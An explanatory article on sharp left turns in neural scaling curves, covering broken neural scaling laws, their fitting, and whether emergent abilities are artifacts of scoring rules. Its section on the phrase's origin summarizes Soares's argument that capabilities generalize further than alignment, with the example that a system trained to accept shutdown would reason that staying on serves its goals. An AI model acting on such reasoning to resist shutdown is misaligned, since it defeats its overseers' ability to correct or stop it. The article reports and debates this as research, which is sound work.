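# Sharp left turns in neural scaling curves and whether they can be forecast

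## What is a sharp left turn in a scaling curve?

A scaling curve plots a neural network's performance against something its developers increase: the amount of training data, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), the number of training steps, or the amount of computation (compute). Performance tends to improve along the curve, often so steadily that a straight line through the results for small networks gives a fair guess about large ones. But the rate of improvement sometimes changes. A sharp left turn, as the term came to be used for scaling curves in late 2022, is a change from slow to much faster improvement.

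Developers decide on large, expensive training runs from the results of small ones. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), who used "sharp left turn" in this sense in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, point out that methods that do best at small scale often lose their lead at large scale. They add that forecasting new capabilities would help with safety as well as engineering. If a curve turns just past the largest experiment developers can afford, a straight line drawn through their results will miss the turn.

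### Power laws, slopes and seeds

The simplest scaling curve is a power law. If *x* is the scale and *y* the error, then

$$y = b\,x^{-c}$$

where *b* sets the height of the curve and *c* the rate of improvement. Multiplying *x* by a fixed factor always multiplies *y* by a fixed factor, wherever on the curve one starts. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$\log y = \log b - c \log x$$

which is the equation of a straight line. Log-log axes do this conversion on paper, since equal distances on them stand for equal ratios: the step from 1 to 10 takes as much room as the step from 10 to 100. A power law drawn on such axes is straight, and *c* is its slope. (Strictly the line falls, so its slope is −*c*; people in the field quote the size and drop the sign.)

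Differences in slope that look modest greatly change how much data it takes to reduce error. At a slope of 0.1, doubling the data removes about 7 percent of the remaining error, and halving the error takes 1,024 times as much data. At a slope of 0.5, doubling the data removes about 29 percent, and halving the error takes four times as much.

Real curves usually need one more constant, a floor *a* that the error will not go below however large the network, which gives $y = a + b\,x^{-c}$. Only the error above the floor follows the straight line, so a plot of the total error flattens as it nears the floor. Caballero and colleagues trace this formula to a 1994 paper by Cortes and colleagues, who related test error to training set size. Hestness and colleagues showed in 2017 that it holds over many orders of magnitude, Rosenfeld and colleagues extended it to model size in 2019, and Kaplan and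 colleagues popularized it in 2020 with compute on the horizontal axis.

Those results mostly concern upstream performance, which is performance on new examples of the kind the network trained on. For a language model, the usual measure is loss, a penalty that grows as the model assigns lower probability to the word that comes next. Downstream performance is performance on separate tasks, such as answering exam questions or classifying bird photographs after seeing a few labeled ones. Upstream loss usually follows a power law. Downstream scores are harder to predict, and most reported surprises involve them.

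Chance also moves the points on the curve. Two training runs with identical settings end in slightly different places because each begins from different random parameter values, and researchers call one such run a seed. Averaging over seeds divides the noise by the square root of their number, so a hundred runs cut it to a tenth. This matters for forecasting because the first sign of a bend may be smaller than the scatter between runs. In their experiment on four-digit addition, Caballero and colleagues averaged more than 1,000 seeds for every point on the curve. Nobody can train a frontier language model that many times, but their network had a single transformer block (the layer from which language models stack dozens) and each run took under two hours on one graphics processor.

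### Breaks and their direction

A break is the region where a scaling curve changes slope. The addition experiment shows a small example of a sharp left turn. The network learned slowly from its first few hundred examples, then the curve changed to a much steeper power law when the training set reached around 415 examples.

"Sharp" can refer to the size of the change in slope or to the width of the break, meaning whether the curve reaches its new slope almost at once or over several factors of ten. Either can occur without the other, since a curve can become far steeper over a long, gentle bend or change slope only slightly at an abrupt one. A sharp left turn is defined by the size of the change, with much faster improvement afterwards. The width of the break has more to do with whether anyone could have foreseen the turn. Caballero and colleagues consider cases with both a large change in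 slope and a narrow break the most extreme, and they include four-digit addition among them.

A break can also flatten a curve or even reverse it for a while. In double descent, which researchers have documented in translation models and others, test performance gets worse as the network grows and then improves again. A formula that can only decrease can't represent this temporary worsening.

The turn is literally to the left on only some plots. Following a curve from small scale to large means moving rightward across the page. If the vertical axis shows accuracy or reward, faster improvement bends the curve upward, which is a left turn. Most scaling plots show error or loss instead, so the same improvement bends the curve downward, which is a right turn.

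Whether a curve appears to turn sharply can depend on whether its axes are logarithmic or ordinary. Suppose that error follows the rule 100/(*x* + 100), with *x* the number of training examples. Going from one example to two cuts the error by about 1 percent, while going from 1,000 to 2,000 cuts it by 48 percent. On log-log axes the curve is nearly flat at first and then turns steeply downward. On ordinary axes there is no such turn, because each example reduces the error by less than the one before. The first reduces it by about one percentage point, and the thousandth by less than a hundredth of one. Caballero and colleagues note that a formula of the same family from earlier work can bend from flat to falling on log-log axes but cannot produce an inflection on ordinary ones. So "much faster improvement" means faster per doubling of scale, not necessarily per example or per dollar.

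### Where the phrase comes from

The term "sharp left turn" comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, and did not originally refer to the shape of a curve. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares predicted that some team will eventually build a system whose abilities carry over to domains far outside its training. It would master physics, bioengineering and psychology without special training in each, well enough to threaten the world more or less alone. At the same moment, he argued, its good behavior would turn out to be shallow and would not carry over. He called this the sharp left turn and summarized it as capabilities generalizing further than alignment.

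Soares argues that training pulls a system toward general competence from many directions, because many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, and those lessons share a simple logical structure. He compares this to sliding into a well. Competence doesn't determine what the system aims at, however, and he sees no comparable pull toward the aims its developers prefer. Competence may even work against the restraints. For example, a system trained to accept being switched off will, once it can reason about its situation, find that staying on serves almost any goal it might have.

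His main example is human evolution. Natural selection selected our ancestors for reproductive success and gave them hunger and sexual desire, which served that end well enough in their environment. When humans became able to reason about reproduction explicitly, they did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms, which let them satisfy sexual desire without reproducing.

Soares made several points that later accounts blur. He had in mind the kind of general intelligence that humans have and chimpanzees lack. The turn could happen through a system rewriting itself, but it doesn't have to. He expected scores on alignment tests to improve before the turn and create false confidence, so he gave little weight to a language model's good answers on moral questions. He conceded that this is awkward for his view, since skeptics will probably stay skeptical until it is too late, but he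 named things that could change his mind, including a better technical understanding of intelligence.

Critics have mainly challenged the analogy with evolution. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, observes that each generation of animals carries out billions of steps of learning, nearly all of which is lost when the animals die, while selection changes the next generation's traits only slightly. He argues that the human leap had causes specific to evolution. Humans began to pass on ideas in bulk, which other animals could not do. Language models already absorb human knowledge in bulk, so on his account they have no such leap still to make. Steven Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, thinks this is only part of the explanation. He argues that progress also needs someone to select the ideas that hold together and keep building on them, and that a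 system able to do all of this unaided could go arbitrarily far beyond what humans know. He judged that the publicly available models of the time could not do so to any significant degree. The analogy alone cannot settle the disagreement, because the two sides differ over which features of evolution AI training shares.

The phrase "sharp left turn" gained a second meaning in November 2022, when the podcast host Michaël Trazzi interviewed Ethan Caballero about broken neural scaling laws. In the interview, it meant a scaling curve's shift from a slower regime to a faster one, and they discussed whether a formula could predict that shift.

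The two senses are easy to confuse because both involve an AI system becoming more capable surprisingly fast. But a turn in the scaling sense concerns a single measure of performance, which may be as narrow as adding four-digit numbers. The small network that turned at 415 examples had no broad abilities and no alignment properties to lose. Soares compares how far competence carries over to new domains with how far good behavior does, and no single curve can show that comparison. A curve of upstream loss might stay straight through the moment he describes, because loss averages over the training distribution and his turn takes place outside it. In Byrnes's version, the decisive change is the arrival of open-ended learning without new training data, which could happen with no increase in model size.

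Soares's turn could still coincide with a break in a scaling curve. He wrote that the arrival of humans sharply kinked the curves of animal airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. If someone had a good measure of competence in unfamiliar domains and plotted it against scale, his turn might well appear as a break. *Sharp Left Turn: a more important problem*, a review defending his post, suggests that the turn could resemble grokking, in which a network that has memorized its training examples begins, much later in training, to solve new ones. Grokking does show up on a plot against training steps, but the plot doesn't show whether the network's goals survived the change, which the reviewer insists is the substance of the claim. Evidence about breaks therefore bears only partly on Soares's prediction, and failing to find breaks would not refute it.

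### Which horizontal axis?

A sharp left turn is a feature of a curve plotted on a particular pair of axes. Caballero and colleagues fitted curves against training data, parameters, training steps, training compute, input length and the compute used to run a finished model. The slides for their conference talk, by Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2023), add the size of the database in which a model can look things up. The choice of quantity changes the question being studied, because it changes what is held fixed.

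The choice of horizontal axis can change the shape of the curve, as it does for four-digit addition. With training set size on the axis, the curve has its steep break at around 415 examples. When Caballero and colleagues held the training set at 992 examples and put training steps on the axis instead, their fitted curve had two breaks. A developer watching one long run would therefore see a different curve for the same task than a developer comparing many finished runs.

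The same compute budget can train a large network briefly or a small one for longer, so researchers often plot only the best result at each budget. A network of fixed size stops improving once it has more data than it can use, so its curve flattens when error is plotted against data, while the curve of best results stays straight because larger networks replace it at higher budgets. Turns can also cancel out. If upstream and downstream error both steepen at the same scale and by the same proportion, plotting one against the other gives a straight line that shows neither turn.

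The public mostly sees progress plotted against calendar time, the axis furthest from a scaling curve. Suppose error follows a plain power law in compute, with a slope of 0.1 and no breaks. If developers use four times as much compute each year, error falls by about 13 percent a year; if they begin to use sixteen times as much, it falls by about 24 percent. Progress by date speeds up even though the scaling curve has not turned. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* makes a related point about better algorithms. A year of algorithmic progress may cut the compute needed for a given quality to a third, but if each further gain in quality took exponentially more compute before, it still does. On a log-log plot of error against compute, such progress shifts the line sideways without changing its slope. A real break in the scaling curve can also be hidden when progress is plotted by date, if spending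 on compute slows just as the network begins to make better use of it.

### Describing a turn, extrapolating through it, anticipating it

People who say that a formula "predicts" sharp left turns may mean any of three things.

The weakest is description, which means the formula can draw a curve through given points on both sides of a turn. This is useful because a single power law cannot do it, but it is only slight evidence that the formula can do more. Caballero and colleagues say their formula, which joins several power laws end to end, can fit any smooth curve in one variable if it has enough segments.

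To extrapolate through a break, a forecaster uses some points that already lie in the break or beyond it to predict the rest of the curve. This is a proper test, since the larger runs are left out of the fit and the forecast can be checked against them and found wrong. Most of the plots in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* use this test. In the addition experiment, Caballero and colleagues forecast the later part of the curve accurately only when the fit included some runs with at least 720 training examples. The turn had come at around 415, so by 720 the network was already on the steep slope, and the formula predicted only how that slope would continue.

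Anticipating a break means predicting where it will come and how steep the curve will be after it, using only points before it. For addition, that would have meant predicting both the turn and the speed of learning after it from runs with fewer than 415 examples, when the network was still learning slowly. Predicting only the location of a turn would still be useful, because a developer would know when to proceed with care.

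The dispute over broken neural scaling laws is mostly about whether the formula can predict when the next break will occur. Skeptics say it can't. Caballero says it can if the break is gradual enough to leave a trace in the earlier points and a very large number of seeds is used to reveal that trace. He and his coauthors acknowledge that no method existed for extrapolating past a sufficiently sharp break sufficiently far beyond the fitted points. They also write that one would "ideally" be able to forecast a whole curve from points before the break, but they could not do this in the addition experiment.

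## How does a broken power law describe the turn?

A power law has a single slope, so it cannot turn. Caballero and colleagues get around this by multiplying it by one extra factor for each break:

$$y = a + b\,x^{-c_0}\,B_1(x)\,B_2(x)\cdots B_n(x), \qquad B_i(x)=\bigl[1+(x/d_i)^{1/f_i}\bigr]^{-c_i f_i}$$

This is called a broken neural scaling law (BNSL). As before, *x* is the scale and *y* is the error. *B*₁ is the factor for the first break, *B*₂ for the second, and so on up to break *n*. With no breaks, the formula reduces to the power law with a floor.

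Each factor has almost no effect at small scale and takes effect gradually as *x* grows. When *x* is well below *d*, the term (*x*/*d*)^(1/*f*) is close to zero, so the factor is close to 1. When *x* is well above *d*, the 1 inside the bracket becomes negligible, the two *f*'s cancel, and the factor becomes (*x*/*d*)^(−*c*). This is a second power law, whose slope adds to that of the first.

As in the plain power law, *a* is the floor and the offset *b* sets the height of the curve. The exponent *c*₀ is the slope before the first break. On tasks where small networks can only guess at random, the curve starts flat, so *c*₀ is zero and *b* is the error from guessing minus *a*.

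Three more constants describe each break:

- *c* is the change of slope. A positive value makes the curve steeper and a negative one makes it flatter, so a sharp left turn is a break with a large positive *c*.
- *d* is the location of the break on the horizontal axis.
- *f* is the sharpness constant, which sets the width of the break. A small *f* means an abrupt break.

A curve with one break therefore has six constants (*a*, *b*, *c*₀, *c*₁, *d*₁ and *f*₁), and each further break adds three, so a curve with three breaks has twelve.

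For a score that goes up with scale, *a* is a ceiling. Some researchers convert the score first. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) fits a one-break BNSL to 1 minus accuracy, on the grounds that the formula describes a positive quantity that falls. It relates accuracy to the model's loss, which shrinks as the model improves, so the horizontal axis is a constant divided by the loss.

### The slope at any point

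To see how the slope changes, set *a* to zero and take natural logarithms of both sides:

$$\log y = \log b - c_0\log x - \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i f_i \log\left(1+e^{(\log x-\log d_i)/f_i}\right)$$

The slope on a log-log plot is the rate at which log *y* falls as log *x* grows. The first two terms on the right contribute *c*₀. In each term of the sum, differentiating the exponent brings out a factor of 1/*f*, which cancels the *f* in front. This leaves

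$$\text{slope}(x) = c_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,S\!\left(\frac{\log x-\log d_i}{f_i}\right), \qquad S(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

*S* is an S-shaped function that rises from almost 0 far to the left of a break to almost 1 far to the right. The break's contribution to the slope therefore goes from almost nothing to almost its full *c*.

At the break, *x* equals *d* and *S* is exactly one half. With a single break, the slope at that point is *c*₀ + *c*₁/2, halfway between the old slope *c*₀ and the new slope *c*₀ + *c*₁, whatever the value of *f*. With several breaks, the slope at each one is still halfway between the slopes before and after it, as long as the breaks are far enough apart that the others contribute either nothing or their full amount. If the error floor *a* is above zero, the formula gives the slope of the error above that floor, and a plot of the total error is flatter.

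The sharpness constant *f* appears only as a divisor of the logarithmic distance from the break, so doubling it doubles the width of the break in powers of ten. Astropy, a software library for astronomers, includes a function of the same form with one break and no floor, *SmoothlyBrokenPowerLaw1D*. According to its documentation, the slope changes over about *f* powers of ten on each side of the break. By the formula for *S*, that range covers the middle 82 percent of the change.

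### A worked example

In this example, *a* = 0, *b* = 1, *c*₀ = 0.1, *c*₁ = 0.9 and the break is at *d* = 1,000,000 training examples. Well before the break, the slope is 0.1, so ten times as much data multiplies the error by 10^(−0.1), or 0.79, a cut of about 21 percent. Well after it, the slope is 1.0, so ten times as much data cuts the error by 90 percent. The table varies the remaining parameter, *f*, to compare an abrupt break (*f* = 0.1) with a gradual one (*f* = 1).

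| Training examples | Slope, *f* = 0.1 | Slope, *f* = 1 | Error, *f* = 0.1 | Error, *f* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.398 | 0.395 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.316 | 0.290 |
| 500,000 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.269 | 0.187 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.236 | 0.135 |
| 2,000,000 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.126 | 0.087 |
| 10,000,000 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| 100,000,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

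With *f* = 0.1, the log-log plot looks like two straight lines meeting at a corner. The middle 80% of the change in slope happens between about 800,000 and 1.25 million examples. At 500,000 examples, half the number at the break, the slope is still 0.10.

With *f* = 1, the same change happens between about 110,000 and 9 million examples, and the plot has a long bend with no visible corner. The gradual curve begins to steepen earlier than the abrupt one, so it stays lower throughout the bend, and the two meet again far beyond the break.

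At 100,000 examples, the gradual curve is 8 percent below the straight line extended from its first segment. The abrupt curve is below that line by about one part in 100 billion, which no experiment could detect. This is why Caballero expects advance warning only from breaks with a large *f*.

### What earlier formulas could not draw

Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, compared four formulas under the labels M1 to M4, and Caballero and colleagues measured theirs against the same four. In the notation used here they are:

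| Name | Formula | Inflection on ordinary axes | Can reverse direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | $y = b\,x^{-c}$ | no | no |
| M2 | $y = a + b\,x^{-c}$ | no | no |
| M3 | $y = b\,(1/x + g)^{c}$ | no | no |
| M4 | $(y-a)/(r-y)^{k} = b\,x^{-c}$ | yes | no |
| BNSL | as above | yes | yes |

M1 is the plain power law and M2 adds a floor. M3 also levels off at large scale, because 1/*x* eventually becomes negligible compared with the constant *g*. In M4, *r* is the error from random guessing and *k* controls how long the curve stays close to *r*.

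An inflection point is a place where a curve stops bending one way and starts bending the other. On ordinary axes, a network that learns slowly, then quickly, then slowly again has an error curve with at least one. Mathematically, the second derivative has to change sign there. For M1 and M2 the second derivative is

$$y'' = b\,c\,(c+1)\,x^{-c-2}$$

and for M3 it is

$$y'' = b\,c\,x^{-3}\left(\frac1x+g\right)^{c-2}\left(\frac{c+1}{x}+2g\right)$$

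When *b* and *c* are positive and *g* is zero or more, every part of both expressions is positive at every scale, so neither expression can change sign. Each further example therefore helps less than the one before it. Caballero and colleagues also describe M3 as a power law in the sum of *x* and a constant, a curve that is flat at first on log-log axes. The rule 100/(*x* + 100) in the previous section has this form, and its second derivative is also always positive.

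Alabdulmohsin and colleagues designed M4 for curves that begin near random guessing. They trained a simple classifier on artificial data for which they knew the best achievable error. Its error stayed near the guessing level at first, dropped quickly, and then settled into a power law. M2 gave accurate estimates only when they discarded all the data from before the power-law stage, whereas M4 worked with the early points included.

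They built M4 from a weighted average of the guessing error and the final error, with the weight moving toward the final error as scale grows. The result is a curve shaped like a descending S, and such a curve can have an inflection point. One of Caballero and colleagues' examples has *k* = 1, *b* = 1, *c* = 2, a guessing error of 3/4 and a floor of 1/4. M4 then simplifies to

$$y = \frac14 + \frac{1/2}{1+x^2}$$

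which falls faster and faster until *x* is about 0.58 and more and more slowly after that.

When *k* is 1, M4 is a one-break BNSL with a first slope of zero, a slope change of *c* and a sharpness constant of 1/*c*. Because *c* sets both the slope change and the sharpness, a steeper curve must also have a sharper break. The general BNSL has separate constants for the two, so it can fit a steep curve after a gentle bend.

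A BNSL curve can turn steeply on log-log axes without having an inflection point on ordinary axes. The second derivative shows that each example helps more than the last only where the log-log slope *s* grows faster than *s*(*s* + 1) per unit of log *x*. In the worked example with *f* = 0.1, this happens between about 650,000 and 1.14 million examples, and the gain per example more than triples over that range. With *f* = 1, the slope still rises tenfold, but never fast enough to meet this condition, so the curve only flattens on ordinary axes.

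### Curves that reverse direction

None of M1 to M4 can fit the fall, rise and second fall of double descent. The first derivatives of M1, M2 and M3 are never zero, so their curves cannot change direction. M4's equation is easier to solve for *x* than for *y*. Solving it for *x* gives exactly one scale for each level of error, but a double descent curve reaches some levels of error at three different scales.

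A BNSL curve can reverse direction because *c* can be negative. Two breaks are enough for double descent. If the first slope is 0.3 and the two breaks change it by −0.5 and then +0.5, the three segments have slopes of 0.3, −0.2 and 0.3, where a negative slope means rising error. Caballero and colleagues fitted a two-break curve of this kind to translation models of increasing width.

The usual explanation of the shape involves overfitting. According to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), a growing model first captures more of the useful structure in its data and then begins to overfit. In the second descent, larger models fit the training data about equally well but can be more compressible, which is associated with better performance on new data. The peak comes where models can only just fit their training set, as *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) describes.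 Adding data can therefore make a fixed-size model worse by bringing it to that point.

Double descent may matter less for forecasting large language models than its prominence in this debate suggests. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models or vision transformers, possibly because common training practices such as early stopping suppress it.

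Because a BNSL can fit a reversal, it can also extrapolate one wrongly. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, point out that if the data end while error is rising, a fitted BNSL continues the rise forever, although in most real cases the error eventually comes down again. The formula can include the break that would bring it down, but the data don't show where to put it.

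### Precedents

Caballero and colleagues took the idea from astrophysics, where smoothly broken power laws are common. Their example is a cosmic-ray measurement by the DAMPE satellite, reported in *Direct detection of a break in the teraelectronvolt cosmic-ray spectrum* (Ambrosi, An and colleagues, 2017). The satellite counted about 1.5 million high-energy electrons and positrons over some 530 days. Fewer particles arrive at higher energies, and the slope of this decline steepens from about 3.1 to 3.9 at around 0.9 teraelectronvolts. On a standard measure of misfit, where lower is better, a single power law scored 70.2 and a smoothly broken one, which has two more constants, scored 23.3.

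A formula with one break had also appeared in machine learning. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, studied language models that they trained on text and then on a limited amount of Python code. Near the end of the paper they combined their results with an earlier scaling law. With the amount of code held fixed and *N* standing for the number of parameters, their equation has the form

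$$L \approx \left(A\,N^{-p} + B\,N^{-q}\right)^{m}$$

Factoring one of the two terms out of the bracket turns this equation into a one-break BNSL without a floor. Caballero and colleagues acknowledge the match and add that Hernandez and colleagues mentioned the equation in passing, without fitting it to data or considering curves with several breaks.

As *N* grows in that equation, the term that falls more slowly comes to dominate, so the curve can only become flatter, the opposite of a sharp left turn. This agrees with the experiments, in which models trained only on a small amount of code stopped improving as they grew, while those trained on text first kept improving, but with a shallower slope.

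The same limit applies to the formula that *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) calls a "broken power-law", the sum of a constant and two power laws. If both power laws have positive coefficients, the formula can describe a slowdown but never a turn to faster improvement. BNSL can describe both because the exponent on its bracket, −*cf*, can be positive or negative.

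Caballero and others have since extended the formula to several quantities at once. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) covers combinations of model size, data, training steps and training settings, with separate terms for the harm from overfitting and from badly chosen settings. *RoboJEPA* (2026), a study of models that predict what a robot will see, fitted both the original formula and the extended one. It fitted the extended formula as a function of model size and data, without the terms for overfitting and badly chosen settings.

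### Fitting the constants

The curve's constants must be fitted to measured points, and with six or more constants there is no simple formula for the best values. Caballero and colleagues first run a grid search, which tries many combinations of values and keeps the one closest to the data. They then start a least-squares routine from that combination, which adjusts all the constants a little at a time to reduce the squared gaps between curve and points. A good starting point matters because the routine only makes small changes that improve the fit, and with this many constants it can easily settle on a poor solution.

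The fitting procedure measures the gaps between the curve and the data on a logarithmic scale, but it adds 1 to every value before taking the logarithm, for numerical stability. When errors are small, log(1 + *y*) is almost the same as *y*, so a 10 percent miss on an error of 0.25 counts several thousand times as much as a 10 percent miss on an error of 0.0025. If the errors enter the fit as plain fractions, the largest runs, which usually have the smallest errors, have little influence, even though they are nearest to the scales that a forecaster wants to predict.

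The number of breaks is a whole number, so a routine that makes small adjustments cannot find it. Caballero and colleagues suggest setting aside the few largest runs in the fitting data. A forecaster fits curves with one break, two breaks and so on to the remaining runs, then chooses the number of breaks whose curve best predicts the runs set aside. The same test can show whether to discard the smallest runs. If a curve has a sharp break early and a gentle one later, fitting a single-break curve to the later points may be enough.

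*Broken neural scaling laws in materials science* (2026) compared formulas using the Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes each extra constant. A broken power law scored best for the effect of adding data, while a power law with a floor scored best for the effect of adding parameters.

Even a close fit can leave the constants uncertain. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues fitted M2, which has three constants, to the image-classification error of a vision transformer that had seen up to 500 million training images. Slopes from 0.24 to 0.40 gave nearly the same curve over that range, because changes in the floor and height offset the change in slope. A slope of 0.24 matched the fitted points best, but 0.40 best predicted the error beyond a billion images. BNSL has at least twice as many constants that can offset one another, and it is often fitted to few points.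 In one set of tests on published results for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, Caballero and colleagues fitted the six constants of a one-break curve to seven model sizes.

Noise makes the problem worse. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) applied a one-break BNSL to the loss recorded at every step of training and found the original fitting procedure very unstable on such jagged curves. The paper then set *a* to zero, fit the curve on log-log axes with evenly spaced points, and replaced the grid search with estimated starting values. After those changes, the formula reliably located the point where learning slows down.

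Choices like these affect the result, and readers often cannot check them. Of the 51 papers on scaling laws that *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed, 28 described their curve-fitting method and 19 provided their analysis code.

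## Do networks really start to improve faster, or does the measurement make it seem so?

A broken power law fits a turn equally well whether the network began to learn faster or the scoring rule hid its earlier progress. If the scoring rule hid it, some other measure was already improving steadily before the turn, and a forecaster watching that measure would have had warning. Researchers have argued since 2022 about which explanation fits the best-known jumps. Scoring rules account for many of them, but some jumps remain under better measures.

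### Jumps on language benchmarks

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of tasks on which language models seemed to gain an ability suddenly. The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a scaling curve, scores stay near chance up to a certain point and then rise well above chance. The horizontal axis is usually training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications done during training.

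One task mixed three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. The smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, even as training compute grew by several orders of magnitude. Scores then jumped at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² training FLOPs. Google's LaMDA models followed the same pattern, but their scores jumped later, at 68 billion parameters and about 10²³ FLOPs.

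Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects from history to law, followed a similar curve in three model families. Models with up to about 10 billion parameters and 10²² FLOPs did no better than guessing, while those with 70 to 280 billion parameters and 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOPs did much better.

The flat part of such a curve can mislead experts. On Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest versions of GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla scored at chance. GPT-3's developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was to blame and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. Google later scored above chance with PaLM, a model of the same general type as GPT-3 but with 540 billion parameters and trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs.

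The model size at which a jump comes depends on more than the task. Wei and colleagues expected better training data to make jumps appear in smaller models. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which LLaMA-13B, with 13 billion parameters and less training compute, outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU.

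Several of the tasks on the 2022 list, including the arithmetic one, came from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tests. Others asked models to unscramble words or answer questions in Persian. The creators of BIG-Bench had already described "breakthrough" tasks and devised a score to find them. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, give it as

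$$\text{score} = \pm\frac{\max y - \min y}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}\,(y_i - y_{i-1})^2}}$$

where the *y*'s are results at successive model sizes. The sign is positive if the best result comes at a larger size than the worst. The score compares the total gain with a typical step between neighboring sizes. Results of 25, 26, 25, 26 and 60 percent give a score of 35, while an even climb of 25, 34, 43, 51 and 60 percent gives about 4. The formula has a weakness that bears on the whole dispute. If a test gives most small models exactly zero, the typical step is zero too, and the score becomes infinite however small the eventual gain.

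*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* defines emergence much more broadly than Wei and colleagues do. It counts any curve with at least one break as emergent, which covers nearly every plot in the paper. Even a curve that merely flattens qualifies, as does one that steepens slightly after improving all along. Wei and colleagues meant that small models could not do the task at all and that nobody could have predicted the change from those models' results. The broader definition drops both conditions, so the number of curves it counts as emergent doesn't measure how often sharp left turns occur.

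### How a scoring rule can create a turn

Suppose the right answer to a question is five tokens long, where a token is a word, part of a word or a digit, and a model scores a point only if all five are right. If it gets each token right with the same independent probability *p*, it scores the point with probability *p*⁵. Raising *p* from 0.1 to 0.5 is a large improvement per token, but it raises the score only from 0.001 percent to about 3 percent. The score then rises to 59 percent when *p* is 0.9 and 95 percent when *p* is 0.99.

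Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this effect, and others like it, produced most of the reported jumps. In their model, the loss per token *L* falls as a plain power law in the number of parameters. The probability of getting one token right is then exp(−*L*). For an answer of *k* tokens the probability is exp(−*kL*), so the error is

$$E = 1 - e^{-kL}$$

When *kL* is large, the exponential is close to zero and the error stays near 1, so the slope of the error is zero. When *kL* is small, 1 − exp(−*kL*) is almost exactly *kL*, so the error falls with the same slope as the loss. If the loss has slope *c*, the slope of the error at any point is

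$$\text{slope of } E = c\,\frac{kL}{e^{kL}-1}$$

which rises from 0 to *c* as the network grows. The error curve has a break although the loss never departed from its power law. In the example below, the answer has five tokens, the loss per token starts at 2, and the slope of the loss is 0.5 throughout.

| Model size (smallest = 1) | Loss per token | Per-token accuracy | All five right | Slope of the error |
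|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 14% | 0.005% | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 53% | 4% | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 82% | 37% | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.063 | 94% | 73% | 0.43 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 98% | 90% | 0.48 |
| 100,000 | 0.0063 | 99.4% | 97% | 0.49 |

A BNSL fitted to this error would have a first slope of zero and a slope change of about 0.5. Schaeffer and colleagues write that in Caballero's account, emergent abilities are real and come from a change in the governing power law, whereas in their own account, a researcher can produce the same appearance from a single power law.

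Under the formula, the slope of the error never exceeds the slope of the loss, so this kind of scoring cannot by itself explain an error curve that becomes steeper than its own loss curve. Longer answers (a larger *k*) don't make the turn narrower. They only shift the accuracy curve sideways on a logarithmic size axis, so that more of the small models score near zero. With a loss slope of 0.5, accuracy takes about a 480-fold increase in size to climb from 10 to 90 percent, whatever the length of the answer. For the same climb to fit within a tenfold increase, the loss on that task would need a slope of about 1.3, which is very steep compared with typical upstream loss.

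Small test sets make the flat part of a scaling curve look flatter than it is. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.3 gets five-token answers entirely right about once in 400 tries. On a test of 100 questions it will most likely score zero, and a reader of the plot will conclude that it cannot do the task.

Multiple-choice tests are discontinuous in a different way. The model earns a point only if it gives the right option a higher probability than any other. With two options, raising that probability from 0.40 to 0.49 leaves the answer wrong, but raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 makes it right. This threshold could explain jumps that exact matching can't. Wei and colleagues had suggested that exact matching might disguise steady progress, but they thought it was at best an incomplete explanation because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where partial credit isn't an issue.

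### Testing the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their account on four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Under exact matching, scores on the longer answers jumped as the models grew. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models beat chance under exact matching, and that accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

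These results show that small models only appeared to lack the skill because of how it was measured. They are weaker evidence about whether the underlying improvement was steady, because the largest model is 26 times the size of the next largest. A break confined to the sizes between them would look like one larger step on a smooth curve.

The second test used published BIG-Bench results. At most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed a jump, as measured by the breakthrough score. In Wei's hand-annotated list of emergent abilities, more than 92 percent of the cases were scored by exact matching or multiple choice. That percentage is weak evidence without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics. If most did, most jumps would appear under them whatever the cause.

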